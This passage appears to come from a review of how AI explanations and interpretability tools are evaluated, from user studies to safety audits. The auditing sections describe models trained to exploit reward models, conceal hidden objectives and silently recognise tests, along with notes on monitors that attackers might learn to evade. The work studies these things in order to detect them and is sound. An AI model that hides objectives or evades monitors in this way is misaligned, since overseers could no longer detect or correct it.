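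Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a faithfulness metric against a different skill, predicting the classifier's output whether or not it was right. They recruited 1,150 people and assigned about 30 to each method in each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps, which might have given away the answer. They did this three times. The score was

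utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

| Task | Most useful of six methods | Least useful | Heatmap unrelated to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, where the classifier relied on the background | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Kit fox or red fox, which the classifier often confused | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

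GradCAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82% on the husky task but was the least useful method on the fox task. Usefulness therefore depends on the task as well as the method.

The faithfulness metric, which measures how fast the classifier's score falls as the most important pixels are deleted, did not predict utility. Some of the methods it ranked highest were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest that pursuing faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but results from only six methods per task are weak evidence for this. Their explanation for the foxes is more convincing. A faithful heatmap can show that the classifier looks at the ears without showing whether it looks for pointed ears or wide ones, and people need to know which.

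### Automatic scores against human ratings

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied proxy scores, the automatic scores that researchers use in place of human judgement. They used examples from HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and select the Wikipedia sentences that support the answer. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Five people rated each system on 25 questions, judging, for example, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

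Most correlations (Kendall's tau) between proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Noisy ratings may not be the only reason. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier study of written explanations in which the best of 11 proxy scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings, while two kinds of human rating had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

The leaderboard's main score, joint-F1, also mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the explanations. It multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the selected sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the results. A system with precision and recall of 0.6 for its answers and 0.8 for its sentences has a joint-F1 of 0.48. If precision and recall for its answers rise to 0.9, joint-F1 rises to 0.72, although the explanations have not changed.

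Schuff and colleagues then calculated tau between joint-F1 and the human ratings for systems submitted within the same 12 months. As this window moved forward in time, tau fell from moderately positive values to lower and sometimes negative ones. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers might, for example, have found ways to raise joint-F1 without helping readers. The decline fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because each window can have contained only a few of the ten real systems, and later systems may have been too similar to rank reliably.

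A proxy that matched these ratings perfectly could still favour the wrong explanation, because the ratings measure what people think helps them. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one of two decision aids but performed significantly better with the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a similar study in which, when the model was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

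### Confidence without accuracy

A plausible explanation can do harm when the reader has no other way to check the answer. If a model's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, they don't help the reader tell the two apart, but they can still make the reader more confident and less inclined to look further.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant, which was wrong on half of them. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of supporting details. The results below are for responses without links to sources.

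| Outcome | AI right, answer only | AI right, with explanation | AI wrong, answer only | AI wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant answered correctly | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the AI's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations raised participants' confidence and lowered their accuracy by 4.6 points. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, and the share who wanted to ask another question fell by more than half. The main statistical test compared the effects of explanations when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the difference between those effects is better established than the drop in accuracy alone.

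The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, explanations change average accuracy by

11.0p − 4.6(1 − p) percentage points

This is positive whenever p is above about 30%, if the two effects stay the same. Explanations can therefore raise average accuracy while making errors harder to catch, which hurts a reviewer whose job is to find errors. Other additions worked better for catching errors. When the AI was wrong, links to sources without an explanation raised accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%, and participants relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves.

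In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness, and explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Higher confidence is appropriate when accuracy also rises, but these averages do not show how accuracy and confidence changed when the model was wrong.

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave reasons why an answer was correct, but were not presented as descriptions of how the AI had reached it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of plausible text, but does not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came closer to that comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of the participants could not solve.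 DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of the problems wrongly. One group saw R1's reasoning trace, and another saw an argument for R1's answer written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
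| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Participants were asked how helpful each text was for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest rating to arguments by a model that had played no part in producing the answer. Evidently, they rated plausibility instead, meaning how well the text made sense of the answer.

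Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this less than their summary suggests. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and led to the same overall accuracy as two-sided arguments. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a 10-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance.

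Participants in the trace group judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of answers and were right 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and were right 67% of the time. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

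### Can people follow a reasoning trace?

Even if a trace came from the computation that produced the answer, readers could misunderstand it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. They removed one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems, then had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence.

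Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four candidate sentences, only one of which had influenced the later sentence. Participants averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Agreement among them was a poor sign of accuracy, since on the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

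One of the paper's examples suggests that the test may be partly responsible. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the restatement had no effect, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. The OR example has the same redundancy. A person who chose the restatement might have been right that the model normally used it, but the test would still mark that choice wrong.

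Accuracy was 21% on Qwen's traces, which is below chance, and 38% on DeepSeek's. Redundancy could also explain the below-chance result, if people consistently chose informative sentences that the model could do without. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of deleting one sentence. Levy and colleagues conclude more broadly that human readings of these texts diverge fundamentally from the model's process, but supporting that conclusion would need a test that also removes sentences in combination.

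### The case for requiring intelligibility

Despite these results, readers' reactions still matter, because maximising faithfulness alone would favour the model's own weights, which nobody can read. Pinto and Paquette argue that an explanation must reach a minimum level of both faithfulness and intelligibility, meaning how well its intended readers can understand it. The two are independent, so a high score on one cannot substitute for a high score on the other.

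Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may be too technical to support a decision. They suggest that language models could translate technical explanations into ordinary prose, with a separate step to verify the result, because a translation can leave out causal claims or invent new ones.

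Intelligibility is a weaker requirement than plausibility. A heatmap that highlights the snow behind a wolf is easy to understand, but snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, the largest gains came on the task where the classifier had this kind of fault. Selecting only explanations that match human reasons would have removed the most useful ones. *Unifying VXAI* points out that people cannot confidently tell whether a strange heatmap is the fault of the model or the explanation, so it still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

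### Crowdworkers, experts and language-model judges

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers or other non-experts who spent an hour or less on short questions. The results show that explanations can mislead people, but not how often they would mislead an engineer who has several weeks to run further tests. Expertise could change the results in either direction. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 68% with GradCAM and 77% with similar training images. With five people in one group and six in the other, there were too few to tell us much about experts in general.

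Larger studies are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges, but these judges can share people's weaknesses. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that explanations written to defend wrong answers made those answers look right to both people and language models. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people and 13,600 from language models for 200 answers to common-sense questions. Arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, and the language models were more sensitive to them. A language-model judge is therefore a poor check on whether an explanation is true, and it could also overstate how much the explanation would persuade people.

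Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language-model judges could identify the important steps in a reasoning trace. They measured a step's importance as

importance = probability of the same final answer after the step − probability before it

and estimated each probability by having the model finish the trace 50 times. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked its work looked much alike. One did not change the probability at all, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a sign error.

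Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that noise in the estimates allowed. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that maximum only on traces with wrong final answers. Du and colleagues conclude that the text contains only part of the information about a step's importance. If so, some of people's difficulty with reasoning traces would remain even for expert readers with plenty of time.

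## Tests on safety tasks

Safety researchers usually want an explanation to help with a task, such as finding out whether a model has an unwanted behaviour or predicting when that behaviour will occur. An explanation could do well on all the scores described so far and still not help with either task. Researchers measure this help directly by giving an investigator one of these tasks and comparing its results with and without an interpretability tool. They call the difference uplift. The investigator is now usually an AI agent, because people are expensive and cannot fairly repeat a test once they know the answer.

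### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the investigator looks for a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues note that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, so the result does not show how much the SAEs added. In another example, from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation leads to dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

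In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each tool separately. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each copy, either weakly or strongly, not to reveal its behaviour, which made 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct, so wrong guesses were not penalised.

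| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the model's internal activations. The study tested five of these: SAEs, activation oracles (described below), two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely.

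The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. On these models, average success was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% with white-box tools. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models that had learned from conversations, the average hardly changed. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

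How useful these tools seem also depends on the baseline they are compared with. They beat ordinary chat on the easiest models, but raw-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models without access to their internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether tool outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour, and found that tools could do well on this check without raising the agent's success rate. For example, one model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but agents asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

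The evidence helped in other cases. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's planted opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance raised this to 8 runs, activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers train to answer questions about the original model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. These were questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after a given set of activations. To use the oracle, a researcher inserts activations into its input at placeholder words and adds a question in English.

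The tests used models with planted secrets. On the Taboo models from the section on control tests, each of which hides a word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. On two of three types of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, which had the model finish a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

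An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that, as anyone with the text could do. The Taboo test is less vulnerable to this because the secret word is not in the text.

Oracles also invent details. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the Taboo test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions.

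### Behaviours that nobody planted

The causes of a real model's faults are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check an explanation against the right answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, check whether it helps to predict what happens when someone edits the prompt. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds behaviours and tests their causes in four steps:

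1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and another model uses the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
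4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard the weak cases.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled it.

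The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had considered each edit worth testing. The researchers also removed behaviours without a clear cause, results that did not replicate and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

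An AI predictor then reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor gets nothing else. Each of the other predictors can also use one tool up to five times. The tool is an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

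| Information for the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE significantly lowered Gemini's score. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not help either.

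### Descriptions without causes

The tools changed some of the predictors' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, usually to "no effect", and its accuracy on these claims fell from 73% to 63%. On claims whose edit had no real effect, answering "no effect" more often raised its accuracy from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

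To find out why the tools did not help, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour (0.6%). This rose to 1.2% when the researchers included descriptions of every word in the conversation, not just the words the predictor had chosen. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the 479 claims and 30% of the claims whose edit had no effect. But adding these clues to the baseline's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all of this information.

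The 0.6% figure applies only to the NLA. An SAE returns a list of feature labels, which would rarely state a cause. An activation oracle can answer a direct question about causes, but its answers depend on what the predictor asks.

In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations represented, but they did not show why Gemma had chosen that name.

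### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think tools do better in auditing games because planted behaviours leave something that doesn't fit the context. With a Taboo model, an investigator can list the concepts in the activations and pick one that never appears in the conversation. This would not work for the randomNum mistake, because its cause is in the prompt and so wouldn't stand out.

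Other experiments support this explanation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. The differences in activations revealed the topic even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces.

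But that remedy does not work reliably. Szablewski and colleagues used several methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, and matched how strongly the models showed them. Mixing in unrelated data made activation oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made them more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The training method mattered more. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A good result in an auditing game may therefore depend on how researchers planted the behaviour.

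CHIVE also differs from auditing games in its task. The investigator in an auditing game has to discover the behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor already knows it and has to judge whether a particular feature of the prompt causes it. A tool could be good for discovery but bad for judging causes, so the contrast does not show that natural behaviours are harder for tools in general.

Supporters of these tools often say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses. In response, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. Each model had the NLA's answer among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But four cases is a small sample, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording could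 have contained hints.

### What CHIVE leaves out

The predictors had read-only access. They could not edit the prompt, which would reveal the answer, or change the model's activations, which could nearly reveal it. This restriction excludes steering and ablation, which provide the best evidence about what a feature or circuit causes. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

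Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that the task has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can use the model could run the edit. They intend it as a proxy for questions that a simple edit can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. If a tool fails where researchers can check its answers, they have reason to trust it less on questions like these. But this reasoning is weaker for causes outside the prompt, which the benchmark does not cover.

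*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this problem by training a model to have such silent awareness. The researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and reverse the order of the two options to cancel any bias towards the last one. The training provides a known answer, but the awareness is again planted.

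### Reading a model or asking it

A tool may seem to uncover a secret that someone could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they control for it by training models whose explanations differ in honesty.

Each of their 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields. One task is deciding whether to buy a car, given details such as its brand, colour and horsepower. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons after their answers, a third learned to give confident reasons based on irrelevant fields, and the rest learned only to answer. A language model was given ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. Another language model used this rule to predict 90 other decisions.

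| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

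When the model's own explanation was honest, it was the most useful addition to the ten decisions. When the explanation was missing or misleading, relevance patching, a refined gradient method, raised accuracy by 3.7 to 4.7 points over the ten decisions alone, and plain gradients raised it by 2.6 to 2.9 points. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing never added more than half a point in either case.

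Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then

0 ≤ best accuracy with D, V and W − best accuracy with D and V ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the information (in nats) that W gives about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If V states the full rule, Y is already certain, so I is 0 and no tool can help. If W adds 0.005 nats, the largest possible gain is 5 percentage points. The gain can't fall below 0 if the predictor is ideal and ignores useless information, which Gemini did not do in the CHIVE experiment.

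Pando's main experiments do not directly measure this difference when an explanation is available, because the predictors with tools did not see it. The table compares using a tool with asking the model, but does not show what a tool would add to an honest answer.

To find out why gradients did better, Zhong and colleagues examined how each method scored the fields. Whether the hidden rule used a field explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variance in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored. Much like the NLA in the Twitch case, the logit lens had detected what was in the input rather than what the model did with it.

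SAEs failed on Pando's rules even though these rules are planted, just as they failed on CHIVE's natural behaviours. In both tests, the causes are visible in the input, so an investigator cannot look for a concept that is out of place. The type of question therefore seems to matter, and so does whether the behaviour is planted. CHIVE did not test gradient methods, so it is unclear whether they help with natural behaviours.

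Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the planting had damaged the Pando models' general abilities. On a chat benchmark, the models' scores averaged 86% of the original model's. When the researchers retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered the most ability. The logit lens's poor result may therefore be partly due to damage to the models.

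Asking a model about itself has limits too, even if it is not trying to mislead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used CHIVE's results to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model uses private knowledge of its internals to answer such questions.

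### Usefulness as a criterion

These experiments add another criterion, usefulness, which researchers can measure as

uplift = result with the explanation − result of the same investigator without it

Uplift depends on the explanation, task, baseline and investigator, so a tool has no single uplift score. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested three white-box tools on 163 medical models with planted biases. All three helped an agent identify racial bias, but steering made it worse at identifying age bias. Without the tools, the agent's performance depended largely on how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). A tool would therefore add little if it were tested only on models whose reasoning reveals the bias.

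How useful an explanation is also depends on its reader. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, which did better without the confident, often wrong details.

Usefulness can also disagree with faithfulness. The most useful tool in AuditBench, raw-text continuation, does not explain the model's internals. And an accurate account of what an activation represents can be useless to someone who needs to know what that activation causes. Two measures of success on the same task can also disagree, though by less. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the hidden rule by 16.8 points but prediction accuracy by only 4.7, because a correct prediction also requires the exact thresholds.

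The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists making white-box tools clearly useful to AI investigators as an open challenge. None of these studies tested whether better scores within one type of tool lead to more uplift, for example by giving an agent SAEs with high and low description scores. The comparison of 90 SAEs found only a weak relationship between scores and steering performance. The relationship is unknown for finding hidden behaviours or predicting natural ones.

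## Which criteria each safety use needs

An explanation can help with one task and not another, so the criteria it should meet may depend on the task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked 35 explainability experts and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria for several uses. Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, but ratings for other criteria varied more with the use. On a scale from 1 to 5, completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing a model and 3.34 for supporting a single decision. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which someone making a single decision usually doesn't need to do.

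These are opinions from a small sample, and Liao and colleagues warn that they may not match people's behaviour. They also don't cover some safety uses, such as monitoring a deployed model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers more uses and lists priorities for each, but doesn't specify which criteria can be relaxed or which error does the most harm. We have to infer that from how each use works and from the experiments on each metric.

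### Finding a hidden behaviour

For audits, the survey prioritises recall (the share of real problems that the search finds) and testing on real cases. A false lead only takes time to check, while a missed behaviour may reach users, so an investigator can accept leads that are probably wrong. If each of 20 leads has an independent 10% chance of being right, there is about an 88% chance that at least one is right.

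A lead can be useful without evidence about causes if a later check can supply that evidence. The survey describes an AI agent investigating a model that may be hiding a gender bias. The agent first tests whether the model's activations contain information about gender, which would not show that the model uses it. It then pushes the activations along the direction that represents gender to see whether the model's answers change.

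Filtering leads by plausibility works badly at this stage because hidden behaviours are often strange. An investigator who discarded implausible leads might never have checked whether a model was adding chocolate to every recipe. But false leads are only tolerable when checking them takes little effort, and in AuditBench agents wasted time investigating faults that models had falsely admitted to having.

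### Arguing that a behaviour is absent

Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the behaviour. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is present before the search, and r the probability that the search finds it if it is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

probability of presence after finding nothing = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

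Suppose p is 20%. A search with an r of 30% lowers the probability only to about 15%, while one with an r of 95% lowers it to about 1%.

The survey gives the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that the model has no deception circuit. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%. Finding a small circuit that is sufficient to produce the model's honest answers does not rule out another circuit that produces deceptive answers to different prompts.

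Even careful analyses can be incomplete. According to the survey, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a type of algebra called group operations, and Stander and colleagues later argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues then showed that both explanations were incomplete. These networks were far smaller than a commercial language model.

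The survey therefore recommends stating exactly what a search covered (for example, the components with the top 10% of attribution scores) and adding behavioural and adversarial tests. Researchers could also estimate r by running the same search on models with planted behaviours, but this estimate may be too high because planted behaviours can be easier to find.

Minimality and plausibility matter less here, since an unnecessary component only adds review time. The most harmful error is a false all-clear, which may also stop people from looking further. This may be why Liao and colleagues' participants rated faithfulness so highly for auditing, at 4.66. They were rating it for audits that end in a judgement, such as whether a model complies with the law, where a false lead does much more harm than at the start of a search.

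### Editing and steering a model

To remove a behaviour, an editor has to change something the behaviour needs, without damaging much else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines two scores for this:

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation / normal performance)

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / total size of the effects on all tested behaviours

If an edit changes the target behaviour by 40 points and two other behaviours by 5 points each, its specificity is 40/50, or 80%. The score depends on which other behaviours the evaluator tests. If the evaluator tests none, specificity is always 100%, however much damage the edit does. The survey reports that ROME and MEMIT, two early methods for editing facts, substantially harmed models' general abilities. Later methods have largely reduced these side effects.

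An explanation used to stop a behaviour can be less sufficient, because breaking one essential step is enough even if the editor doesn't understand the others. But a high necessity score on the test prompts is not enough if the model has a backup mechanism that produces the behaviour on other prompts. The survey also warns that a suppressed capability can return with further training. The worst error is therefore probably believing that an edit has removed a dangerous capability when it hasn't. Testing the edited model on new prompts and after more training would help catch this error.

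For steering, necessity matters less than the measured effect on the output, because a direction that makes a model more honest is useful even if the model doesn't normally rely on it to be honest. A description of when the feature fires is a poor substitute for that measurement, as the feature for the word "primary" showed. The effect also has to hold on new inputs. According to the survey, steering directions often work less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when they stop working.

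### Monitoring a deployed model

A monitor has to detect a behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested, using little enough compute to run all the time. The survey therefore lists robustness and scalability as priorities. False alarms matter too. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct.

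Description scores are a poor basis for choosing a feature to use as a monitor. Tian and colleagues found that a feature with an excellent score can still fail to activate on most passages similar to those that activate it.

A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, not a complete account of the mechanism. The signal doesn't have to cause the behaviour, but such a signal may stop accompanying it when the inputs change or when an attacker learns to avoid triggering the signal. The worst error is a miss that nobody notices, so the survey recommends checking monitors continually on live data and combining them with safeguards that examine the model's outputs.

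### Human review of a single decision

For decision support, participants in Liao and colleagues' study gave the highest ratings to showing the model's uncertainty (4.31), being open about the explanation's limits (4.24), faithfulness (4.22) and being easy to understand (4.07). They considered completeness and stability less important here than for other uses, which makes sense if the reviewer only needs to understand the case at hand.

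Participants gave a lower rating, 3.43, to agreement with what the user already knows, a criterion close to plausibility. But people may not judge explanations by the criteria they say are important, and convincing explanations can make them more confident in wrong answers. The most harmful error is approving a wrong decision because its explanation is convincing. Evaluators should therefore report reviewers' performance on cases where the model is wrong, as well as their average accuracy.

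### Reasons required by law

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell them they can ask for a statement of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out any principal reason, but the Bureau advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

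These rules put accuracy above plausibility. A lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how the factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the requirement. One is to discourage discrimination, since a false reason could hide a decision based on a protected characteristic. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. A false reason is the most serious error because it defeats both purposes.

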